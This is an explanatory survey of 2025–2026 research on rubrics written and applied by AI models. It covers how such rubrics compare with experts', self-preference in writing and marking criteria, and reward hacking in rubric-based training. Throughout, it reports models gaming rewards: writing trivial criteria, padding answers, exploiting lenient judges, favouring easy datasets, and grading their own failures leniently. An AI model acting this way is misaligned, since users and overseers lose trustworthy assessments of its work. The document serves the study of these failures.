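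With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, SVR scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% when the judge used its own rubrics and 83.1% when it used the experts'. Four other judges scored between 77% and 82% with the bank. Weighting mattered most, since accuracy fell to 64.3% when the six criteria counted equally, only about 5 points better than with the judge's own rubrics.

SVR almost closes the gap in accuracy, but it doesn't show that a model can infer people's criteria from a request. The system had tens of thousands of examples of what people chose, drawn from HelpSteer3, one of the collections behind RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed examples whose text overlapped with the benchmarks, but the rest may still reflect similar tastes. An AI choosing essays for a teacher it has never met has no comparable record of her choices.

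The learned criteria also differ from the experts' criteria. SVR and the experts' rubrics led to different verdicts on 307 of the 1,147 pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. In one case, a user asked for help polishing a personal statement. The experts' rubric required a revised text, but SVR favoured a tidy list of suggestions because it had no criterion for whether the answer completed the task. SVR was also weaker on safety, scoring 83.8% against 92.5% for the experts' rubrics.

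### Testing rubrics before using them

Other methods don't need a record of people's choices and improve a rubric by testing it on answers. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model write five candidate rubrics. For each criterion, the system calculates how often a strong model's answers meet it minus how often a weak model's do. If the strong model passes 80% of the time and the weak one 30%, the difference is 0.5. The system keeps the rubric with the highest average difference. It then adds criteria from the other four, checks for requirements in the request that the rubric doesn't cover, and writes deliberately flawed answers to see whether the rubric catches them. Finally, it removes criteria that the weak model meets noticeably more often than the strong one, or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

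To test the generated rubrics, the researchers ranked eight models' answers once with those rubrics and once with the experts', then measured how similar the rankings were, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rubricon averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.359 for a first draft and 0.393 for the method by Shen and colleagues. On RubricBench, Rubricon was right for only 59.8% of the pairs to which it gave clearly different scores. A coding agent free to build rubrics by any method reached 59.3%, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

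*GenRubric*, which trains a model by checking whether answers written for one rubric also do well on others, reached similar agreement on 700 health, finance, law and research questions. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.453 on the same kind of ranking measure, ahead of the much larger GPT-5.2 (0.434) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.406). Reinforcement learning had raised the model's score from 0.324, and the cross-checking accounted for most of that gain. But agreement fell to 0.209 when the researchers compared only the three best answers to each question. The rubrics were better at separating good answers from poor ones than at choosing among good ones, as a teacher with several strong essays has to do.

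*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for bad answers that a rubric would let through. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. For instance, a rubric that only checks that an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model repairs the rubric, and the system accepts the repair only if the faulty answer now loses marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

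On nine sets of answer pairs, accuracy was 70.1% with a rubric straight from the model and 77.1% with the revised one. Most of the gain came from writing out the bad answers, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the model just described possible faults. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria, not more of them. The researchers didn't use RubricBench, so these figures can't be compared with SVR's. The method also depends on a model to detect each fault. If neither the attacker nor the judge flags that an answer should have asked for the interest rate, the rubric doesn't change.

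### Newer models

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% on RubricBench without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. Writing a rubric raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's score from 56.5% to 64.4% but lowered a large Qwen3.5 model's from 63.7% to 57.6%. The experts' rubrics gave 83.1%, about 19 to 26 points more than the models' own. The 83.1% comes from a different judge, but the choice of judge probably matters little, since six of the seven judges in the original study scored between 82% and 86% with the experts' rubrics. The gap for these newer models is about as large as it was for the earlier ones.

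A narrower test of more recent models follows up the savings and SQL cases. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected questions that require a firm answer the supplied evidence can't support. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of them. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. A rubric failed if an unsupported answer scored at least as high as an honest one.

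One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence provided included no prevention trials. A rubric written by one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

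Better models wrote rubrics that withstood the attack more often. Opus 5's rubrics failed in 8% of cases, those by the three GPT-5.6 models in 10% or 11%, and those by the small GPT-5.4-mini in 26%. On 45 questions chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, Opus 5's rubrics failed 36% of the time, while rubrics based on a checked statement of what the evidence supported never did. Telling the models to guard against overclaiming didn't solve the problem. The exact rates are uncertain, because the failure rate for one set of rubrics and answers ranged from 33% to 76% depending on how a model checked the answers for unsupported claims.

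Recent models do better when experts supply part of the standard. In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), finance experts wrote general guidance once, such as what evidence is acceptable and how to divide the points. For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol researches the expected values and writes the rubric, then Claude Opus 5 reopens every source and repeats the calculations. The system calls in a person if the rubric fails its checks.

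On three finance benchmarks, these rubrics tracked the experts' scores as closely as the best competing method did, and more often contained the specific values that experts expected. Analysts at the company that built the system also preferred them in a blind review. Finance suits this approach because many of the criteria are figures that a second model can check. A teacher's taste in essays has no such figures to check, but she could write her preferences down once and use them for every issue.

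## Whether self-written criteria favour the model

A model that writes a rubric and then does the work can benefit from what the rubric contains. Suppose the teacher asks an AI to write the introduction to the school magazine and check it against its own rubric. The rubric might contain criteria that almost any introduction would meet, or criteria that match the AI's strengths, which its own draft would meet more often than other good drafts would. Or the criteria might be fair, and the AI might mark its own draft leniently. The made-up figures below give an example of each of these three cases.

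| Criterion | Chance that the AI's draft meets it | Chance that another model's draft meets it | Chance that the AI passes its own draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mentions the school" (easy) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Opens each paragraph with its main point" (matches its strengths) | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| "Makes a parent want to read on" (marked leniently) | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The criterion about mentioning the school raises the AI's score but wouldn't help it beat the other model. The criterion about main points raises its score and helps it beat the other model, and the teacher would probably find that criterion reasonable. The two drafts are equally good on the last criterion, and the only error is in the marking.

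A model can write criteria that favour its own work without intending to. If it has learned to open paragraphs with the main point, it has probably also learned that good writing does so, and it would honestly recommend the habit to anyone.

### Why easy criteria pay

Suppose training rewards a model for the share of its own criteria that its answer meets. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ* and the answer meets it with probability *pᵢ*, then:

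expected reward = (sum of *wᵢ* × *pᵢ*) ÷ (sum of *wᵢ*)

This is a weighted average of the probabilities. The model can raise it by writing better answers or by replacing hard criteria with easier ones. If every *pᵢ* is 1, the reward reaches its maximum of 1, however poor the answer. Criteria such as "is written in English", "mentions the school" and "has at least two sentences" would make this possible. Changing the weights doesn't prevent it, because any weighted average of ones is one.

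A rule about the number of criteria doesn't help either, since a model can also score 10/10 on ten trivial criteria. Under Yu and colleagues' mixed reward, a model that writes ten demanding criteria of equal weight and meets seven gets 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.55 from its own rubric and the format term. With ten trivial criteria it gets 0.7. To cancel that gain of 0.15, its score on the reference rubric, which has a weight of 0.3, would have to fall by 0.5, and a reward with no reference term would leave the gain intact.

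The derivation shows what the reward encourages, but a particular model may never learn to do it. When Yu and colleagues rewarded a model only for meeting its own rubric, its rubrics became worse guides for a judge. Easy criteria are only one possible reason.

Rubrics written in good faith can also become trivial. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a method that trains a rubric writer and an answering model in turn. Sometimes all the answers earned the same reward, which left the answering model with nothing to learn from. This almost always happened because every answer already met every criterion.

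Some developers tell the rubric writer not to do this. For example, the instructions in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) forbid "trivially true" criteria. But the model must then recognise which criteria are trivial, and models are poor at spotting defects in rubrics.

### Tests that suit their author

Few studies directly test whether models choose criteria that favour their own answers. A good study would have several models answer the same requests and write a rubric for each request. An independent judge would then score every answer on every rubric, to show whether each model's answers did unusually well on its own rubrics. The closest experiments make this comparison using whole tests written by the models instead of rubrics.

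In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write test questions and answer keys in mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models, so 1 means average. Models' relative scores on their own tests were higher than on tests written by people, by an average of 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding.

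The largest cause was wrong answers in the key. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, so the mistake is marked correct. These errors accounted for 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of topics accounted for 18% and 11%, and the style of the questions for the rest. A rubric can contain the same kind of error if a criterion states the expected answer.

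*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of writing a test from the effect of marking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four less common languages, and all three translated them into English. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher (out of three) on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and on average each model ranked itself first.

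One comparison suggests that a test can suit its author unintentionally. When Gemini wrote texts in Bemba, a language of Zambia, and translated them afterwards, its translations had an average error score of 8.5. When it had to write each text together with a translation, the score fell to 2.7. Having to supply the translation seems to have led it to write texts it could translate. An AI writing criteria for a task it is about to do might similarly leave out those it would struggle to meet, although translation is very different from writing rubrics. The researchers chose less common languages because all the models translate common ones almost perfectly, so the effect may be smaller for everyday requests.

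AI systems that carry out research projects come closer to choosing their own standard. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) gave two such systems a choice of 20 datasets to test a new method on, with names that didn't indicate difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best earlier score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% when it couldn't. It seemed to prefer easy tests, though this didn't clearly benefit it, because a high earlier score is also harder to beat. The other system, Agent Laboratory, mostly chose the first four datasets on the list.

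A favourable choice is not enough to show intent. Stronger evidence would be a model writing in its reasoning that it picked a criterion because it could meet it, or switching criteria whenever researchers changed which one favoured it. Luo and colleagues looked for something like this switching in two AI systems. They offered two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors to the test data that lowered one measure more than the other. With one of the measures listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which it was the less favourable one. The researchers found no evidence of intentional misuse in either system. But Agent Laboratory picked its measure while planning, before it had any results, so it could hardly have known which one would favour it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against intent, and both systems ran on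 models that are now old.

### Lenient marking

Researchers have studied self-preference in marking much more thoroughly than in writing criteria. The main difficulty is that a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that some earlier measures risk confusing bias with a real difference in quality.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this by using criteria that a program can check. Some were instructions from IFEval, such as to use no commas. Others were the hidden tests for programming problems in LiveCodeBench. Twelve models produced answers and then judged everyone's, one criterion at a time. For each judge, the researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had definitely failed, and calculated:

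self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5, which means it is 50% more likely to pass its own failures than those of other models. The ratio is 1 if the judge passes both at the same rate.

On the programming tests, six of the twelve judges had ratios above 1.5. GPT-5's ratio was 20 even though 97% of its verdicts were right, so a judge can be strongly biased and still make few errors. On IFEval, eleven judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Some judges showed no bias on one test or the other.

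Part of the effect could arise because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, the ratio for GPT-OSS-120B fell from 6 to about 1 in the hardest group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in all but the easiest group, where it had no wrong passes of its own. Difficulty therefore explains some, but not all, of the apparent self-preference.

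The researchers also used HealthBench, where many of the physicians' criteria require judgment. Self-preference shifted scores by up to about 10 points out of 100, with the largest shift for Gemma-4B, a small Google model. GPT-5 gave itself 4 to 5 extra points. The researchers measured these shifts against the majority verdict of five large models because no doctor had marked the answers. Judges were more biased on criteria that penalise a fault, and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals, than on plain instruction following.

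A rubric may not reduce the bias at all. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

rank bias = average place from the other seven judges − place from the author

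If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 2 places. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias (2.94 places) and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest (0.32). The average was 1.26 without the rubric, measured on a random 100 of the questions.

The rubric consisted of five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. Judges scored each answer on these but could then rank the answers however they liked. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. So scoring answers on a rubric didn't make judges impartial. The experiment didn't test what would happen if the rubric scores decided the ranking. The other judges may also be wrong about which answers are best, and the physicians'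 review is incomplete.

The judges in both studies marked work against criteria they hadn't chosen, so neither study can show whether models write rubrics that favour themselves. But both show that good criteria from someone else don't stop a model from marking itself generously.

### Separate models for writing, doing and marking

An obvious safeguard is to give these jobs to different models, or at least to separate copies of one model. Programming shows why this might help, because agents routinely write tests for their own code. In *FeatureArc* (2026), only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. This rose only to 54.9% when the agent's tests covered every stated acceptance criterion.

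Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to build and test three small web services from written specifications. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the first copy's conversation, wrote its own tests from the specification and then added more after reading the code. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of 46 planted faults, and the second copy's caught 95.4%. Tests that the second copy wrote from the specification alone caught 90.6%.

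The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so it hadn't written easy tests to hide bad work, but it had failed to test some of what it got right. In one service, a key that stops a payment from going through twice had to belong to the user, not to a single login session. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it. A fresh copy corrects for this kind of omission, though it also used more computation on testing, which may explain some of the gain.

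GPT-5.5, a tester from another company, caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder had. GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester, since the study compared only one pair of models. The result also doesn't show that a second copy is good enough for marking essays, because here a computer ran the tests and no model could be lenient. Pombal and colleagues found that when models give the verdict, they also favour other models from their own family.

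Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, tested the opposite arrangement. A small model (4 billion parameters) split a task into parts, wrote a weighted rubric for each part before starting it, then did the work and scored it. The researchers warn that if both the rubric and the work are rewarded based on the final result, they can adapt to each other and raise the scores without improving the work. They therefore trained the model's rubric writing on attempts they had checked for success or failure, rewarding rubrics that scored the successes higher. The table shows the share of tasks completed in a game about crafting objects. Kimi is a separate, much larger model.

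| Who writes the criteria | Who marks the work | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The small model | The small model | 72.3% |
| Kimi | The small model | 71.4% |
| Kimi | Kimi | 73.1% |
| The small model, after rubric training | The small model | 74.8% |

Using Kimi, an outside model, made little difference. Rubric training helped slightly more in this game. It helped much more in a second game that required several agents to coordinate, raising the success rate from 51.1% to 60.3%. Checked results were more useful than an outside model. However, both games have clear outcomes to check, unlike a magazine introduction.

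### Panels and outside criteria

A panel dilutes each judge's bias. If one of five judges moves its own answer up by 1.22 places and the other four are neutral, the average moves by about 0.24. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote. This reduced self-preference, and accuracy stayed the same or rose, but some bias remained. Including good judges mattered more than including many families. Ansari and colleagues also recommend panels of mixed families. Hiding the authors' names is easier but does almost nothing, since showing them reduced the bias by 0.09 places.

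A panel of models can write the standard as well as apply it, though it can't correct a preference that all its members share. Yuan and colleagues had seven models pool ideas for topics, reword one another's questions and correct one another's answer keys. They then gave more weight to tests whose results agreed with the combined test. This cut the models' advantage on tests they had written to nearly zero, and the correlation with scores on a test written by people rose from 0.66 to 0.83.

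Outside reference criteria help more, because the model no longer chooses what counts. They prevent easy criteria and criteria that match the model's strengths, unless the outside author happens to share those strengths. They don't prevent lenient marking, as the HealthBench result shows. Someone also has to write them, and a person who has asked for a magazine introduction probably hasn't written a rubric for it.

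### Rewarding rubrics that tell good from bad

Another approach lets the model write the rubric but changes what earns the reward. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write both rubrics and answers. A separate judge, much smaller and never trained further, used each rubric to score a better and a worse answer to the same question. The reward for the rubric was:

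reward = 0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) + 0.3 × format term

The format term is 1 if the judge can read the rubric and 0 if it can't. If a rubric has ten trivial criteria, both answers score 1, so the gap is 0 and the reward is only 0.3. If a rubric gives the better answer 0.9 and the worse one 0.4, the reward is 0.65. Both answers come from the model itself, so a criterion the model always meets adds nothing to the reward, even if other models would find it hard to meet.

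EvoLM has no human labels for which answer is better, so one method is to assume that an answer from later in training beats an earlier one. This usually makes sense if training is working. But if the answers are only getting longer, a criterion that rewards length will separate later answers from earlier ones and earn a high reward. The rubric would then favour the way the model's answers are changing, even if they aren't improving.

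Rubrics need to score successes above failures. When Lyu and colleagues added a reward for rubrics that spread the scores out, regardless of which answers scored highest, success in the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. A rubric that ranks every failure above every success can receive the same reward for spread as one that gets the order right.

On twelve tests of mathematics, programming and other skills, the EvoLM model averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.7% for a model trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1. Using separate models to write the rubrics and the answers gave the same 69.3%. EvoLM's rubrics became more concrete. For one mathematics problem, a single criterion stated the expected answer, an area of 144, and carried 80% of the weight. A small judge can easily apply such a criterion, but if the model had miscalculated the area, the rubric would have rewarded the same mistake in its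 answer.

The researchers also compared the rubrics with experts' rubrics on unfamiliar questions, checking whether both gave the same answer in a pair the higher score. EvoLM's rubrics agreed with the experts' on 58.4% of pairs from HealthBench and 59.3% from ResearchQA, a set of research questions. GPT-4.1's rubrics agreed on 52.5% and 51.0%, and guessing would give about 50%.

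## Whether fixed criteria narrow the task

A rubric can distort a piece of work even if it is unbiased and the judge applies it carefully. Suppose an AI writes the introduction to the school magazine, and the rubric gives points for mentioning the play, thanking the staff and naming the editors. Each of these gets a sentence or two. No criterion covers whether the introduction is dull, so an AI working for points has no reason to cut the third thank-you. The listed items take up space and effort that could have gone to anything the rubric leaves out.

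A longer list only partly solves this, because it is easier to say what an answer should contain than to foresee every way it can go wrong. The teacher could list five things to mention in under a minute, but to rule out the failures she would have to think of each one, such as a misspelt name, a joke about a pupil who has left, or a spoiler for the best story. Rubrics therefore tend to have more presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, than absence criteria, which reward it for avoiding something or being free of errors.

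### When the judge gives credit by mistake

The fullest study of this effect is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which a team at Scale AI published in May 2026. A model's rubric score can rise without its answers improving, either because the judge gives credit for criteria the answers don't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important even though the judge is right about every criterion. The team measured these two causes separately.

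They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. In one pair of runs the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three much stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science ones. In the other pair it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92% in both subjects. The panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated:

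exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all the new credits

With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credit that the model hadn't earned rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Models two and four times as large showed the same rise under GPT-4o-mini, although their answers were better overall.

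Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of these mistakes, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't say. In the rest, the answer was on topic but didn't make the required point. To test how little a judge may need to give credit, Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on some criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%.

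### When the rubric leaves things out

A better judge prevents many of these errors, but it can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. After the medical run with the strong judge, the Scale AI team had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

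In the ratings they gave without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics averaged 26 criteria per prompt, with presence criteria holding 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 26% to 60%, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to any medical answer without understanding the case. Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall. The share of claims that were false didn't rise with the score. These are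 correlations, and the team doesn't treat them as proof that the imbalance caused the decline.

The judges without the rubric still had criteria. Their instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness, and required them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. Judges with those instructions will tend to mark down a model whose answers have tripled in length, so the 78.4% depends partly on how the instructions were worded.

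The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench's clinical conversations, where overall quality fell by 0.24, probably because of the questions themselves. The team notes that HealthBench's own rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence criteria. That balance can't explain the smaller fall in these ratings, because neither the training nor the judges without a rubric used HealthBench's criteria.

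Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, reproduced the reversal with the same starting model and medical questions. GPT-5.4, given the same instructions as the Scale AI judges, preferred the trained model's answer to the original's only 3.1% of the time. They tried to fix this by adding two general criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct, but the figure rose only to 4.3%. Giving more weight to the existing absence criteria raised it to 8.5%. Two extra items make little difference to a list of 26, and a model can make up the lost points on other criteria.

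Their own method, FORK, worked much better. It splits an answer into sentences and calculates precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Coverage is the usual weighted share of criteria met. The reward is:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

Suppose an answer of 20 sentences covers 70% of the rubric and half its sentences are necessary and correct, which gives it a reward of 0.58. If the model pads the answer to 40 sentences, coverage might rise to 80% while the share of necessary and correct sentences falls to 30%. The reward would then drop to 0.44, whereas an ordinary rubric score would rise. With FORK, the trained model won 68.0% of comparisons with the original, and its coverage was only about 3 points lower than with the standard reward.

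FORK counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a listed criterion, so it treats a useful warning that nobody thought to list as padding. It removes real padding by tying the answer more closely to the rubric, which could narrow the task further if the rubric is incomplete.

### Buying back a vital point

Adding up criteria can also rank a dangerous answer above a safer one, even when the rubric lists everything that matters. Suppose a rubric for a medical emergency has one vital criterion with a weight of 5 (tell the person to call an ambulance) and eight easy ones with a weight of 1 each, such as a reminder to drink water, for a total of 13. An answer that omits the ambulance but meets all eight easy criteria scores 8/13, while an answer that says to call the ambulance and meets two easy criteria scores only 7/13.

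A heavier weight would fix this case. If the vital criterion has weight *w* and there are *n* easy ones, an answer that meets the vital criterion and *k* easy ones beats an answer that meets only the *n* easy ones when *w* > *n* − *k*. Here *w* would have to exceed 6. With 25 easy criteria and the same *k*, it would have to exceed 23, and someone would need to adjust it whenever the list grew.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as criteria compensating for one another and shows that models learn to exploit it. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model trained on that reward answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians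 had written for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, puts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group adds its weight to the score only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit whatever else the answer contains. In the example above, suppose the ambulance shares a group with two easy criteria and the other six form two groups of three. The answer that omits the ambulance scores 6/13. The answer that includes it scores 7/13 if the two easy criteria it meets are in the ambulance's group, but nothing if they are in the other groups, which seems harsh on an answer that got the main thing right.

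The researchers tested several rewards on Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model, and gave the answers two scores. Coverage is based on HealthBench's criteria for each case. Appropriateness is based on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
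| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric (groups reworded, with failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shorter answers and new weights barely helped, so neither length nor the choice of weights explains the fall in appropriateness. Grouping recovered about a third of it. Giving the whole list a single overall mark did as well as ProRubric and is much simpler, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that their best version used one overall mark. In these methods, no criterion earns points alone. None of them restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level, though that model reached it with cautious answers that missed most of the case-specific criteria.

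The fall also depended on the subject. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose 16.0 in writing. Two judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers can't explain why writing was an exception. Still, training on a fixed list doesn't always make work worse, and medicine, the subject of most of these studies, may be an unusually bad case.

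### Changing the criteria during training

If a model learns to exploit criteria because they never change, varying them may help. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of the rubric at each training step. They judge all answers to a question by the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A habit that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to look well organised, then earns points only at steps that keep that criterion.

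GPT-4o-mini judged an 8-billion-parameter model's answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers separately. When no criteria were dropped, the score Claude gave on hard medical questions peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. Dropping 60% gave slightly worse results than dropping none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough.

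Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the scores further.

The best score at any point in training was about the same with and without dropout, so dropout mostly prevents a later decline. Stopping training at the best score would work about as well, but the training judge's score doesn't show when that is. The Scale AI team found a signal that doesn't require a stronger judge. They had the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

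*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds new criteria during training, which dropout can't do. The model being trained wrote eight video scripts for each request. When all eight received full marks on some of the criteria, GPT-5.4 compared the scripts and replaced up to three of those criteria. In one case, every script included all the elements the user had asked for, so GPT-5.4 replaced that criterion with one about whether the ending explained the earlier clues. A script in which the ghost turned out to be a fear of failure got zero because it didn't account for the supernatural events.

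Replacement criteria that targeted a flaw in the scripts raised the average score from 71.98 to 75.80 out of 100, while those that described a desirable quality raised it only to 73.96. This somewhat supports writing more absence criteria, at least once there are real outputs to check for flaws. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, but five doctoral students also compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the new method's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13.

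Fan and Yoon revise the wording and weights of existing criteria instead. For example, they might change "considers the patient's location" to require that the answer ask for the location. To keep the rubric from drifting towards whatever the model already does, they accept a new wording only if it brings the judge's assessments closer to those of a panel of stronger models and a separate check finds that the requirement hasn't changed. They give more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails, but never enough for an optional point to outrank an essential one. The judge also scores whether the answer contains the required content and whether it is supported, and the lowest score counts.

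This raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary training with a fixed judge. Much of that gain did not require changing the rubric. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.8%, but a different training algorithm reached 76.6%. Each setting was run only once.

Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on the final rubric alone. It scored 9.04 on HealthBench's hardest questions, compared with 13.02 for the full method and 8.83 for the untrained model. A rubric revised to catch the mistakes a model makes late in training seems poorly suited to the start of training. Similarly, after criteria drift, a list that suits the fortieth essay may not be the best one for the first.

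### One list for one task

All these results come from repeated training on thousands of questions. A teacher's AI that writes ten criteria before choosing essays uses the list once and doesn't change as a result. It might still neglect what isn't on the list, but the training studies can't show how much.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports in an appendix that putting the rubric in the untrained model's prompt raised its score on the medical rubrics from 0.25 to 0.75. When the model couldn't see the rubric, training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. So a written list strongly and immediately affects what a model includes. The experiment didn't measure whether the rest of the answer suffered.

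*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Shin tested whether models given a narrow task mention a serious problem outside it. Each of 64 written radiology cases described a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Four models nearly always reported the second finding when asked for all significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The models did the requested work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have scored highly on a test of that task alone.

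Stronger models varied on 24 of the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always left out the second finding, as did GPT-5 in its few usable replies. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it at least 83% of the time, even when instructed to mention only the nodule.

Shin answers the objection that the models did as they were told by noting that instructions produce the same omissions in people. In the best-known experiment, about half of those counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. In another, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules missed a picture of a gorilla. The behaviour is similar, but the causes probably differ. People have limited attention, whereas these models could report the finding when asked an open question. In either case, a patient whose doctor reads only the nodule report has a finding that the doctor doesn't see.

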